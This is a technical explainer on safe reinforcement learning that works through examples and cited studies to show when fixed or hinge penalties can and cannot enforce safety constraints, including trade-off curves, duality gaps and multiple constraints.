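With G = 1 and M = 1,000, the agent takes the risky action whenever ε is below 1 in 1,001. Besanson analyses a single decision, but the threshold is the same if the agent faces the choice repeatedly until the first violation. A constraint that requires the probability of violation to be zero excludes the risky action for any G and any positive ε.

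The example fixes the penalty M first and chooses ε afterwards, so it shows that no single penalty is safe for every ε. Besanson draws the slightly stronger conclusion that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee a hard constraint. But if the designer knows ε, any M above G(1 − ε)/ε is enough.

The stronger claim is nevertheless true where the risk can shrink smoothly to zero. Suppose the warehouse robot can always stop in time at up to 1 metre per second, and above that speed hits somebody at a blind corner with probability 0.01(x − 1)². With a penalty P for a collision, the designer minimises

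−x + 0.01·P·(x − 1)²

above the safe speed. This is the quadratic penalty again, and its optimum is x = 1 + 50/P. At P = 1,000, the robot takes the corner at 1.05 metres per second and hits somebody once in 40,000 passes. A larger P reduces that risk but never removes it. Although the designer charges a fixed amount for each collision, the expected penalty is flat at the safe speed because the probability of a collision is.

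### When the probability has a lower bound

A finite threshold returns if the risk can't be arbitrarily small. If every unsafe choice causes a violation with probability at least q_min, and none gains more than B over the best safe choice, then any penalty above

B / q_min

makes all of them worse than the safe choice.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) applies this idea to aircraft that switch between an untrusted controller and a safe backup. Its main result is for deterministic systems, but the paper extends it to random ones. An unsafe policy can collect at most r_max/(1 − γ) in total reward. If it reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at least p, a penalty above r_max/(p·γⁿ·(1 − γ)) makes its expected total negative. If rewards are never negative, a safe policy's expected total isn't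 either, so it is higher than the unsafe policy's.

The difficulty is that, without further information, the designer can only assume that p is at least the smallest transition probability raised to the power n. If that probability is 0.1 and n is 10, then p could be as low as one in ten billion. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the penalty comes to about a trillion.

In some environments every policy carries some risk, and the designer can ask only for the policy with the lowest probability of failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty for this case whose size is

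(R_max − R_min)·D/C

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. C, the "controllability", is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. Like B/q_min, the formula divides the largest possible task gain by the smallest possible difference in risk. In the paper's four-state example, C falls towards zero as the outcomes of actions become more random, so the penalty grows without limit.

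Calculating C requires the failure probabilities of all policies, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a practical algorithm that leaves C out and estimates the rest of the penalty from the rewards and values seen so far. In a random environment, the penalty then rises gradually as the agent accidentally enters unsafe states. This may be acceptable in a simulator. But 1/C matters most when violations are rare, and an agent that seldom fails has few chances to correct its penalty.

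A finite penalty can limit the risk of a breach even when it can't eliminate it. Suppose ignoring the constraint could save at most 50 units of task cost per run, compared with the best policy that never breaks it. An optimal policy's expected penalty can't exceed 50, because otherwise the safe policy would have a lower total cost. With a penalty of 5,000 for each run that contains a breach, the probability of a breach is therefore at most 1 percent. A penalty of 500,000 lowers that limit to 0.01 percent.

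Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a bound of this kind for limits on the accumulated safety cost of a run. They add the cost so far to the state, which lets the policy take account of how close the run is to its limit. The penalty that guarantees a breach probability of at most α grows in proportion to 1/α. To match the requirement that no run ever exceeds the limit, they set the penalty to infinity. The bound guarantees only that the policy is feasible, so it may be more cautious than α requires. (Language model training has a similar bound, covered later.)

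### Discounting and long-run safety

Discounting causes a separate problem that no penalty size can fix. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The first has a 0.5 probability of an immediate crash, but if the robot survives, it stays safe forever. The second has a 0.0001 probability of a crash at every step, so a crash is certain over unlimited time. A designer who wants the highest probability of never crashing should prefer the first route.

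With γ = 0.99, the second route has the lower expected discounted penalty, about 0.01P compared with 0.5P for the first, because most crashes on the second route happen far in the future. Doubling P doubles both penalties, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only when γ rises above about 0.9999, a threshold that depends on the crash probability.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general result that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't translate a safety objective into discounted rewards that have the right optimal policies whatever those probabilities are. But *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that, as γ tends to one, maximising a suitable discounted reward becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe, even when the system observes its state only partially.

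Requiring safety for ever may also be too strict. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) points out that objectives of this kind are sensitive to tiny changes in the transition probabilities. If the crash probability per step changes from zero to one in a billion, the probability of staying safe for ever drops from 1 to 0. No amount of testing could distinguish the two cases with certainty. And if the robot in the example only has to work for 1,000 steps, the second route is safer, with a crash probability of about 10 percent, and the discounted penalty ranks the two routes correctly.

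### Policies that never rule out an action

The safe value function theorem also fails for reinforcement learning with *entropy regularisation*, even in a deterministic system. This widely used method adds a bonus for policies that spread their probability over many actions, which helps them explore, and a number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), where the value is the total the policy can expect after taking that action. This probability is never zero, so the policy can still take any unsafe action under any finite penalty.

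*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a finite penalty can provide a weaker guarantee, called δ-safety. A policy is δ-safe if, in every state of the viability kernel, each action that leads out of the kernel has a probability of at most δ. For any positive δ, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and as close as the designer likes to the solution of the constrained problem.

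Suppose there are two actions, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worse by 10 units. The policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.000045 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 5. To keep this probability low, the penalty must grow with the temperature. Massiani and colleagues found in a small grid world that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

Making δ smaller takes a comparatively small increase in the gap. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 6.9 units gives δ = 0.001, and doubling the gap gives one in a million. But δ applies to each decision separately. A policy that spends 1,000 steps at the edge of the kernel, with a 0.001 chance of leaving it at each step, has a 63 percent chance of leaving it at some point.

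Massiani and colleagues prove that above a finite penalty, the most likely action in each state of the kernel is always safe. Designers can therefore make the deployed system fully safe by having it always take the most likely action, even though the randomised policy it came from isn't.

Entropy regularisation also has a safety benefit. A safe policy has fewer actions to spread its probability over in states close to failure, so the entropy bonus pushes it away from those states. In one experiment, the reward drew a pendulum towards an angle of 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood more disturbance to their actions. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

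### The cost of very large penalties

In theory, a designer who doesn't know the threshold can just choose an enormous penalty. A fairly large one sometimes works with modest drawbacks, as a weight of 1,000 did in the drone experiment by Yun and colleagues. But Massiani and colleagues advise choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, because very large ones can make the problem hard to solve.

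One reason is *ill-conditioning*, meaning that the objective is far steeper in some places or directions than in others. In the speed problem with a quadratic penalty and μ = 1,000, gradient descent is stable above the limit only if the step size is below 0.002. Below the limit the slope is just 1, so each step raises the speed by less than 0.002 metres per second. Gradient descent therefore takes more than 500 steps to bring the robot's speed from zero to the limit, and more than 500,000 when μ = 1,000,000.

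Large penalties also make the training signal noisy. Belouadah and colleagues note that P3O relies on a large enough penalty coefficient, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradient. The problem is worst for rare violations. With q = 0.0005 and a penalty of 2,000, the expected penalty is 1, but nearly every run has a penalty of 0 and a few have 2,000. Estimating the average penalty to within about 10 percent takes roughly 200,000 runs. About 61 percent of 1,000-run batches contain no violation, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the policy learns from them.

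When violations are common, as they often are early in training, a large penalty can discourage exploration. An untrained policy that keeps failing near a hazard may learn to stay well away from it before discovering that the goal lies just beyond. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a patch of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning.

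The safe value function theorem assumes exact values for every state, but a neural network that learns values for some states also changes its estimates for similar ones. If a lost state has a value of −418,000 and the safe state next to it has a value of −10, even a 1 percent spillover lowers the safe state's estimate by about 4,000, far more than any difference in task cost. The policy may then avoid safe states near the edge of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold for such approximations, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety.

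Excess caution also appears in the benchmark by Belouadah and colleagues. EPO, an algorithm that uses a separate network to set its penalty, had average safety costs of only 10.9 to 19.2 on the five locomotion tasks, against a limit of 25. On four of the five, it earned a lower return than their own method, which also stayed within the limit.

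## Why can no weight reach some safe solutions?

Tuning the weight in a weighted sum works only if some weight gives the constrained solution. There may be no such weight, even when a low weight gives an unsafe system and a high one gives an overcautious system. In the warehouse example, the weighted sum selected route A, the right answer, only at weights between about 0.67 and 0.75. If route A took 61 seconds instead of 60, it would still be the fastest route within the battery limit, but no weight would select it. Its total would be lower than B's only at weights below 0.70, and lower than C's only at weights above 0.73.

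### An example with one variable

Ramirez and colleagues give an example where this happens whatever the limit ε, as long as it lies between 0 and 1:

minimise cos x on [0, π/2], subject to sin x ≤ ε

As x increases, the task cost falls from 1 to 0 and the constraint quantity rises from 0 to 1, so the solution is the largest x that the constraint allows. With ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, where the task cost is about 0.866 and the shadow price is tan(π/6), or about 0.577.

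The weighted sum is cos x + w·sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − w·sin x, is negative, so the graph bends downwards throughout and its lowest point must be at one end of the interval. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. A weight below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit by 0.5, the largest violation possible. A weight above 1 gives 0, which is safe but has a task cost of 1. At a weight of exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives π/6.

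Setting the weight to the shadow price, w = 0.577, doesn't help. The total then has zero slope at π/6 because it reaches its maximum there, 1.155, which is twice the total at π/2.

### The shape of the trade-off curve

On a plot with the constraint quantity on the horizontal axis and the task cost on the vertical axis, each solution is a point. The solutions that no other solution beats on both counts form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line with slope −w. Minimising the total means sliding that line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching the curve.

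If the curve sags towards the lower left, the designer can make the line touch it at any chosen point by changing the line's tilt. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges towards the upper right, so the last point the line touches is always one of the two ends. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021), which gives this example, compares gradient descent to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. Changing the weight changes the plane's tilt, but the pebble still ends up in one of two corners.

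In general, a weighted sum reaches only the points on the *convex envelope* of the trade-off curve, which is the path of a string pulled tight underneath the curve. In the cosine example, the string is a straight line between the curve's two ends. At a constraint quantity of 0.5, the string is at a task cost of 0.5, well below the constrained solution at 0.866. In the warehouse, a string from B to C passes through 60.7 seconds at 70 percent of the charge. Route A is just below the string if it takes 60 seconds and just above it if it takes 61.

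A bulging curve means that loosening the limit has increasing returns. In the cosine example, violating the limit initially reduces task cost by 0.577 units per unit of violation, and this rate rises as the violation grows. So if any violation is worthwhile, the largest possible violation is better.

### A hinge penalty on the same example

A hinge penalty can recover the missing solution, because it stops rewarding the optimiser for staying far below the limit:

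minimise cos x + w·max(sin x − 0.5, 0)

Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and the total falls to √3/2, or about 0.866. Beyond π/6 the total is cos x + w·sin x − 0.5w. This part of the graph bends downwards again, so its lowest point is at one of its ends, either π/6, where the total is √3/2, or π/2, where it is 0.5w. The safe solution, π/6, has the lower total when 0.5w > √3/2, which means w must be greater than √3 (about 1.732), three times the shadow price of 1/√3.

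At a weight of 1.7, the total at π/2 is 0.85. The optimiser therefore selects the largest possible violation for a net gain of about 0.016.

| Weight | Weighted sum selects | Hinge penalty selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | π/2 (violation 0.5) | π/2 (violation 0.5) |
| 1.1 | 0 (safe, task cost 1) | π/2 (violation 0.5) |
| 1.7 | 0 (safe, task cost 1) | π/2 (violation 0.5) |
| 1.8 | 0 (safe, task cost 1) | π/6 (safe, task cost 0.866) |

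When the limit is stricter, the shadow price is an even smaller fraction of the weight the hinge needs. For a general limit ε, that weight must be above √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is 1 + 1/ε times the shadow price. At ε = 0.1, the shadow price is about 0.10 and the threshold is 1.11, eleven times as high.

As in the warehouse example, a weak optimiser can hide the problem. At any weight above 0.577, the hinge total rises just to the right of π/6, so small downhill steps that start on the safe side will settle around π/6. At a weight of 1, the total rises by only 0.048 from there to a peak at π/4, then falls to 0.5 at the unsafe end. A designer who tested this weight only with gradient descent from a safe starting point would never see the maximum violation.

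### When some risk is acceptable

Massiani and colleagues proved, as the previous section described, that a large enough finite penalty prevents failure in certain deterministic systems. The same paper shows that this result doesn't hold for problems where the designer tolerates a small risk.

In their example, a system in a safe state can either stay there, which earns nothing, or take a risky action. The risky action earns a reward of 1 but leads one step later to failure, which the designer penalizes by p. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01. If the policy takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward is θ and its discounted risk is 0.1θ. The best policy that meets the limit therefore has θ = 0.1.

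The penalised total, which the system now maximises, is

θ − p·0.1θ = θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the total increases with θ, so the policy always takes the risky action, and its risk is ten times the limit. If p is above 10, the policy never takes it, which is safe but gives up all of the reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 10, the total is zero for every θ and all policies tie. (This counts only the first choice. If the system chooses again at every step until it fails, the right probability is 1/11, but the threshold is still 10.)

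Changing the risk limit has no effect on the penalised total, as with the battery limit in the warehouse, even though a limit of 0.05 would raise the correct probability to 0.5. A stricter requirement of no risk at all is easier to enforce here, because any penalty above 10 gives the right policy.

A hinge could also solve this problem, but only if the designer applies it to the policy's average risk. The total θ − w·max(0.1θ − 0.01, 0) then has its maximum at θ = 0.1 for any w above 10. Applying the hinge to each run separately doesn't work. A run that fails has a discounted cost of 0.1, which is 0.09 over the limit, so the expected total is θ(1 − 0.09w). This is again a straight line in θ, with the threshold moved to about 11.1. Applying the hinge to the average risk requires an estimate over many runs, so the designer can't implement it by changing the reward at each step.

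Entropy regularisation, the bonus for spreading probability over several actions, also produces intermediate policies. For a single choice at a temperature of 0.1, a penalty of 12.2 gives θ = 0.1. But a penalty of 11 gives θ = 0.27, nearly three times the permitted risk, so the designer still has to find the right penalty by trial and error.

### Equal values, different policies

For any weight, Lagrangian relaxation gives a lower bound on the best feasible task cost. The *duality gap* is that cost minus the highest such bound over all weights. In the cosine example, the bound at weight w is min(1, w) − 0.5w, which peaks at 0.5 when w = 1. The best feasible task cost is 0.866, so the gap is 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366.

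*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the duality gap in constrained Markov decision processes is zero for a general class of policies. The gap is also zero in the two-state example. If the task cost is the negative of the reward, the best feasible policy has a task cost of −0.1. At a weight of 10, the relaxed total is −θ + 10(0.1θ − 0.01), which is also −0.1 for every θ.

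The gap closes because policies can randomise. Suppose the cosine problem's limit has to be met only on average. Tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average constraint quantity of 0.5 and an average task cost of 0.5, which is exactly the bound. Random mixtures fill in the space between the curve and the straight line beneath it. However, they provide only the weaker kind of guarantee. In this example, half of the runs violate the limit by the largest possible amount.

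A zero gap means that the penalised and constrained problems have equal optimal values, but not necessarily the same solutions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every solution of the constrained problem also optimises the weighted total at the best weight, but a policy that optimises this total may not solve the constrained problem. In the two-state example, the policy that always fails has the same total as the right one, so optimising the total doesn't favour either.

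Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. At any fixed weight, the weighted total has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. Whenever it does, the best weight must produce a tie between the right policy and at least one wrong one. Picking out the right policy can then be as hard as solving the constrained problem from the start. (Their main example, in which a robot has to divide its time between two areas, has two constraints and belongs to the next section.)

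*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* similarly cautions that the theorem doesn't make every such problem solvable. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, the paper shows only that the gap is approximately zero if the network is flexible enough. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero gap for some problems with continuous states even when policies can't randomise. It also warns that recovering the best policy from the best weight can be difficult.

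The gap can also reappear when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in some range, and the designer judges each policy by its worst case over that range. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

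### Trade-offs in real problems

How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the trade-off curve, which designers seldom know. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking the curve's shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first. Degrave and Korshunova add that the shape depends on the model as well as on the two quantities being traded off. In their demonstration, the same pair of losses gives a sagging curve with one model and a bulging curve with another.

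Bulging curves occur in engineering. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) studies where to put material to make a structure both light and stiff. The trade-off curve consists of separate segments, and even when each segment is convex, the whole curve may not be. The paper concludes that trying more weights can't overcome this limitation. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tested a range of weights on a curve that bulged throughout, and the weighted sum selected only the two ends.

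In machine learning the evidence is more mixed. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can reach bulging parts of the curve, using both to reduce bias in a classifier. The two methods found similar curves, although the weighted sum needed more trials. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around AI agents, avoids weighted sums for the reason given above, but found narrow trade-offs on its own benchmarks. In one case, one design was best on both objectives. Even the sparsity example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a neural network could keep at most half of its parameters, had no gap in the middle, as the proportion kept fell steadily from 84.5 to 25.3 percent when the weight was increased.

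A search that finds no suitable weight may have been too coarse or too narrow. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of the 20 weights they tried came close to 70 percent. A weight of 1 gave 54 percent, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75 percent. They acknowledge that a weight between the two might well have worked. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000, looking for one that reduced violations without clearly lowering the return. In a navigation task called CarGoal, none of them did, but the sweep included no positive weight below 0.3.

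A designer can try weights between the two that gave different results. If the result keeps switching between the same two solutions as the interval shrinks, a weighted sum probably can't reach anything between them.

### The SafeLife penalty sweep

An older experiment, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), found an abrupt jump in trained agents' behavior as the penalty grew. Its grid world contains patterns of cells that grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Agents earn points for creating or removing certain patterns and lose none for wrecking others on the way. To discourage this damage, Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted a penalty λ for every cell that changed from its starting state and gave the same amount back if the agent restored it. In levels without random growth, λ = 1 seemed a reasonable compromise, though safety was still poor. With larger penalties,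 the agents tended to do nothing and never completed their goals.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps over the penalty weight λ on tasks from SafeLife, a public benchmark since October 2020 (Wainwright, *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, 2020). When agents had to remove patterns, small penalties made little difference to either performance or safety. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly. Side effects fell only after that, and soon reached almost zero because the agents had given up on the task. Weights & Biases found "no intermediate sweet spot", and both performance and safety suffered between the two extremes. In the harder task of creating patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse than one that took no action at all.

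A bulging trade-off curve can't fully explain the jump, even though it resembles the cosine example. If training finds a true minimiser, raising the weight can never increase the quantity it multiplies, so safety should not get worse as the weight rises. Either training failed to find the minimiser or the penalty measured the wrong thing. Wainwright and Eckersley had already found both kinds of problem in levels with random growth, where the penalty also counted changes the agents hadn't caused and this noise drowned out the reward.

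In some sweeps, a middle value works well. *BSO* (2026) tried eight safety penalties from 5 to 50 while fine-tuning a small language model. A penalty of around 30 made the model safer without much loss of helpfulness. Low penalties barely reduced harmful responses, and results worsened again from 40 upwards.

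## What changes when several constraints share one penalty?

With several constraints, a penalty also trades one kind of safety against another. Suppose two safety costs each have a limit of 1, and two policies do the task equally well. Policy P has costs of 1 and 1, so it meets both limits. Policy Q has costs of 0 and 1.9, so it breaks the second limit. With both weights at 1, the weighted sum is 2 for P and 1.9 for Q, so the optimiser selects Q even though it breaks a limit.

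### Compensation between constraints

Q wins because it is far enough below the first limit to offset its violation of the second. The designer can prevent this by putting a separate hinge penalty on each cost, which is zero whenever that cost is within its limit. Another common arrangement applies a single hinge to the sum of the two costs, here with a limit of 2. The table includes a third policy, R, which exceeds each limit by 0.5.

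| Policy | Costs | Weighted sum | Separate hinges | Pooled hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0, 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled hinge gives P and Q the same penalty, so Q scores higher if it does the task even slightly better. Raising the weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies a violation of zero. A strict constraint on the pooled cost would also allow Q. Lowering the pooled limit to 1 would guarantee both separate limits as long as the costs can't be negative, but it would also rule out P.

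If Q is the only alternative, changing the two weights can help, because P has the lower total whenever w₁ is less than 0.9·w₂. But if there is also a mirror-image policy with costs of 1.9 and 0, P beats it only when w₂ is less than 0.9·w₁, and no pair of positive weights meets both conditions. This is the same problem as the bulging trade-off curve, but between two safety costs.

With separate hinges, a smaller violation of one limit can still offset a larger violation of another. Q, which breaks one limit badly, scores better than R, which breaks both moderately. This matters if the weights are too low or if no policy can meet both limits.

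Pooling also hides differences in kind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone network. Collision avoidance has to hold in every state, a limit on communication delay may apply statistically over a window of time, a battery reserve may apply to a whole mission, and regulators may set the limits on radio interference. A single number can't express all of these cleanly. (Averaging allows a similar compensation between runs, or between prompts in language model training, which a later section covers.)

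### Choosing the weights together

A designer might hope to tune the weights one at a time. Suppose the warehouse robot has three routes, with hinge penalties on time near people, where the limit is zero, and on charge above 80 percent:

| Route | Travel time (s) | Time near people (s) | Charge used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 4 | 70 |
| F | 70 | 0 | 84 |
| G | 95 | 0 | 78 |

Only route G meets both limits. With both weights at 2, the totals for routes E, F and G are 68, 78 and 95, so the robot takes E. That route passes too close to people but stays well within the battery limit, so the designer raises only the weight for people, to 10. The totals become 100, 78 and 95, and the robot switches to F, which breaks the battery limit. The battery weight of 2 had been too low from the start, but this didn't show while the robot was taking E. To get route G, the designer needs a weight above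 8.75 for people and above 6.25 for the battery.

The two weights also determine how violations of one constraint trade off against violations of the other. With weights of 10 and 2, one second near a person counts as much as five percentage points of charge over the limit. A designer who tuned each weight against travel time may never have considered that tradeoff.

The designer therefore has to search over combinations of values, and each added constraint multiplies the number of combinations. Five trial values for each of four constraints make 5⁴ = 625 combinations. In the driving experiments of *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), one training run took nearly 20 hours on eight GPUs. On that hardware, 625 such runs would take about 17 months.

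If each constraint has a separate hinge and the penalty is exact, the designer can make every weight large instead of searching for suitable weights, though large penalties have their usual drawbacks. This doesn't work with a weighted sum, because large safety weights make the system overcautious.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two constraints in which even a complete search over the weights fails. An agent moves between a base R₀ and two regions, R₁ and R₂, that it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to the base. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

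The right policy is to toss a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places. No policy can do better, because the agent spends at least two thirds of its time in the two regions under any policy.

In the penalised version, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. (The full formula also subtracts a third of λ₁ + λ₂ at every step, but this is the same for all policies.) The possible weights fall into these cases:

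| Weights | Best policy in the penalised problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every opportunity | Half the time at the base, so at least one region gets too little |
| One exactly 1, the other below 1 | Never visit the region with the lower weight | That region gets no time |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | R₂ gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | R₁ gets no time |
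| Equal and above 1 | Stay in either region | No time at the base |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | Any division of time that the rules allow |

When the weights are equal and above 1, the agent could choose a region at random at the start and stay there. On average over many runs, each region would get half the time, which meets both constraints in expectation. But the agent would spend no time at the base, and in any single run it would never visit one of the regions.

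The right policy is optimal only when both weights are exactly 1, and there every other policy is optimal too. At those weights, every policy earns 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 per step. That equals the best feasible value, so the duality gap is zero, but it gives the optimiser no reason to prefer the right policy. (The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose keeps changing the weights while the agent runs, and the section on adjusting weights describes it.)

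A separate hinge penalty on each region's long-run fraction of time would work. Moving one unit of time to the base from a region that already falls short adds one unit of reward and w units of penalty, so any weight above 1 gives the even split. But as in the earlier example with a tolerated risk, the designer can't produce a hinge on an average by changing the reward at each step.

### Separate limits for each component

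Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, normally returns one pooled cost per step. In its CarGoal2 task, a car has to reach a series of goals, and the cost combines penalties for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compares an agent with one limit on the pooled cost to an agent with a separate limit and adjustable weight for each component.

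Both agents aim to keep the average violation per run near zero. Both trained for three million steps, with five random seeds and 1,000 test runs per seed. The designer can change the limits after training, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested each agent at several settings. For both agents, the total cost in the table is the benchmark's pooled cost.

| Separate limits | Return | Total cost | Pooled limit | Return | Total cost |
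|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 each | −0.33 | 4.30 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 each | 5.24 | 2.82 | 5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 each | 10.55 | 6.26 | 15 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| 15 each | 14.15 | 12.45 | 25 | 12.5 | 17.2 |

In the last row, the agent with separate limits earned 13 percent more return at 28 percent less total cost. The limits within a row differ in size, so the comparison is between the trade-offs the two agents reach. The pooled agent was clearly better at the strictest setting, possibly because three limits of zero left the agent with separate limits too little room to explore.

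Separate limits also let the designer decide which danger to allow, whereas with a pooled limit the mixture depends on the optimiser. Raising only the hazard limit from 0 to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, while the cost for moving vases stayed about the same. Raising only the limit for moving vases increased the vase cost from 1.67 to 5.16 and hardly changed the hazard cost.

The advantage was smaller in two other tasks. In CarButton2, the agent with separate limits earned a return of 5.64 at a cost of 16.86, against 4.7 at 16.0. In CarPush2, its return was about the same (5.16 against 5.3), but its cost was lower (9.42 against 12.4). The agent with separate limits also had a separate network to predict each cost, so part of the gain may come from better predictions rather than from preventing compensation between constraints.

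### When the algorithm changes the weights

Some learning algorithms rescale the signals they receive, so the effective weights differ from the ones the designer set. Girgis and colleagues studied this in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score, called its *advantage*, is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

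With several signals, the designer can combine the task reward and the penalties first and then standardise the result. Girgis and colleagues call this scalarising rewards. The designer can also standardise each signal separately and combine the results, which they call scalarising advantages. When the designer combines first, signal k has an effective weight of

λₖ·σₖ/σ_S

where σₖ is that signal's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. Suppose the goal reward has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the lava penalty has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. The lava penalty then has slightly more influence than the goal (0.30 against 0.27), although its weight is nine times smaller. And since σ_S depends on every weight and varies between groups, changing the battery weight also changes how much the lava penalty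 counts in each group.

They tested both orders in a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares are lava. The agent has to reach a goal, and its battery loses 5 percent of its capacity per step unless it stops to recharge. Stepping on lava and letting the charge fall below 10 percent each count as a violation. Each violation rate had a limit of 1 percent, and the weights adjusted during training. Combining first pushed both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there. Standardising first let the rates rise towards their limits, and the five training runs differed less from each other.

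With fixed weights, combining before standardising reduced lava steps almost to the minimum at a lava weight of just 0.01, and adding a battery penalty made no difference. Standardising first let the designer adjust lava steps gradually, and the agent reached the goal more often. Although the weights were more faithful, the constraints still traded off against each other. Adding the battery penalty led to more steps on lava at lava weights up to 0.5, much as a higher weight for people sent the warehouse robot over its battery limit.

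In the grid, combining first led only to excess caution, but in a driving benchmark called NAVSIM, fixed weights led to worse safety. Girgis and colleagues began with a model that had learned from human driving and trained it further on four scores: avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a mixture of progress and comfort. They tested equal weights of 0.25 each and tuned weights that put 0.8 on the drivable area, where the starting model was weakest. The table shows results on 450 difficult real scenes, where 1 is the best possible score.

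| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 |
| Equal weights, combined first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.876 | 0.968 |
| Equal weights, standardised first | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 |
| Tuned weights, combined first | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 |
| Tuned weights, standardised first | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
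| Adjusted weights, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.868 |
| Adjusted weights, standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 |

All four versions with fixed weights made more progress than the starting model but did worse on all three safety scores, even though the equal weights gave safety three quarters of the total weight.

The exchange rule probably can't explain the whole loss. In the equal-weight version that combined first, the three safety scores fell by 0.33 in total. Progress rose by 0.13, but it makes up only five sixteenths of the fourth score, so it added about 0.04. The other parts of the fourth score would have had to improve a great deal to offset the safety losses on these scenes. Training used different, generally easier scenes, where the balance may have been more favourable.

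Adjusting the weights during training improved all three safety scores, especially with standardised signals. Drivable-area compliance still fell short of the 0.99 target, and the best version scored lower on progress than the starting model.

### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Several constraints can also make training harder, even when some policy meets them all. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the directions in which each constraint would change the policy. Two constraints are redundant if these directions nearly coincide, as with a speed limit and a boundary that a fast car tends to cross. They conflict if the directions are nearly opposite, as with a maximum and a minimum speed.

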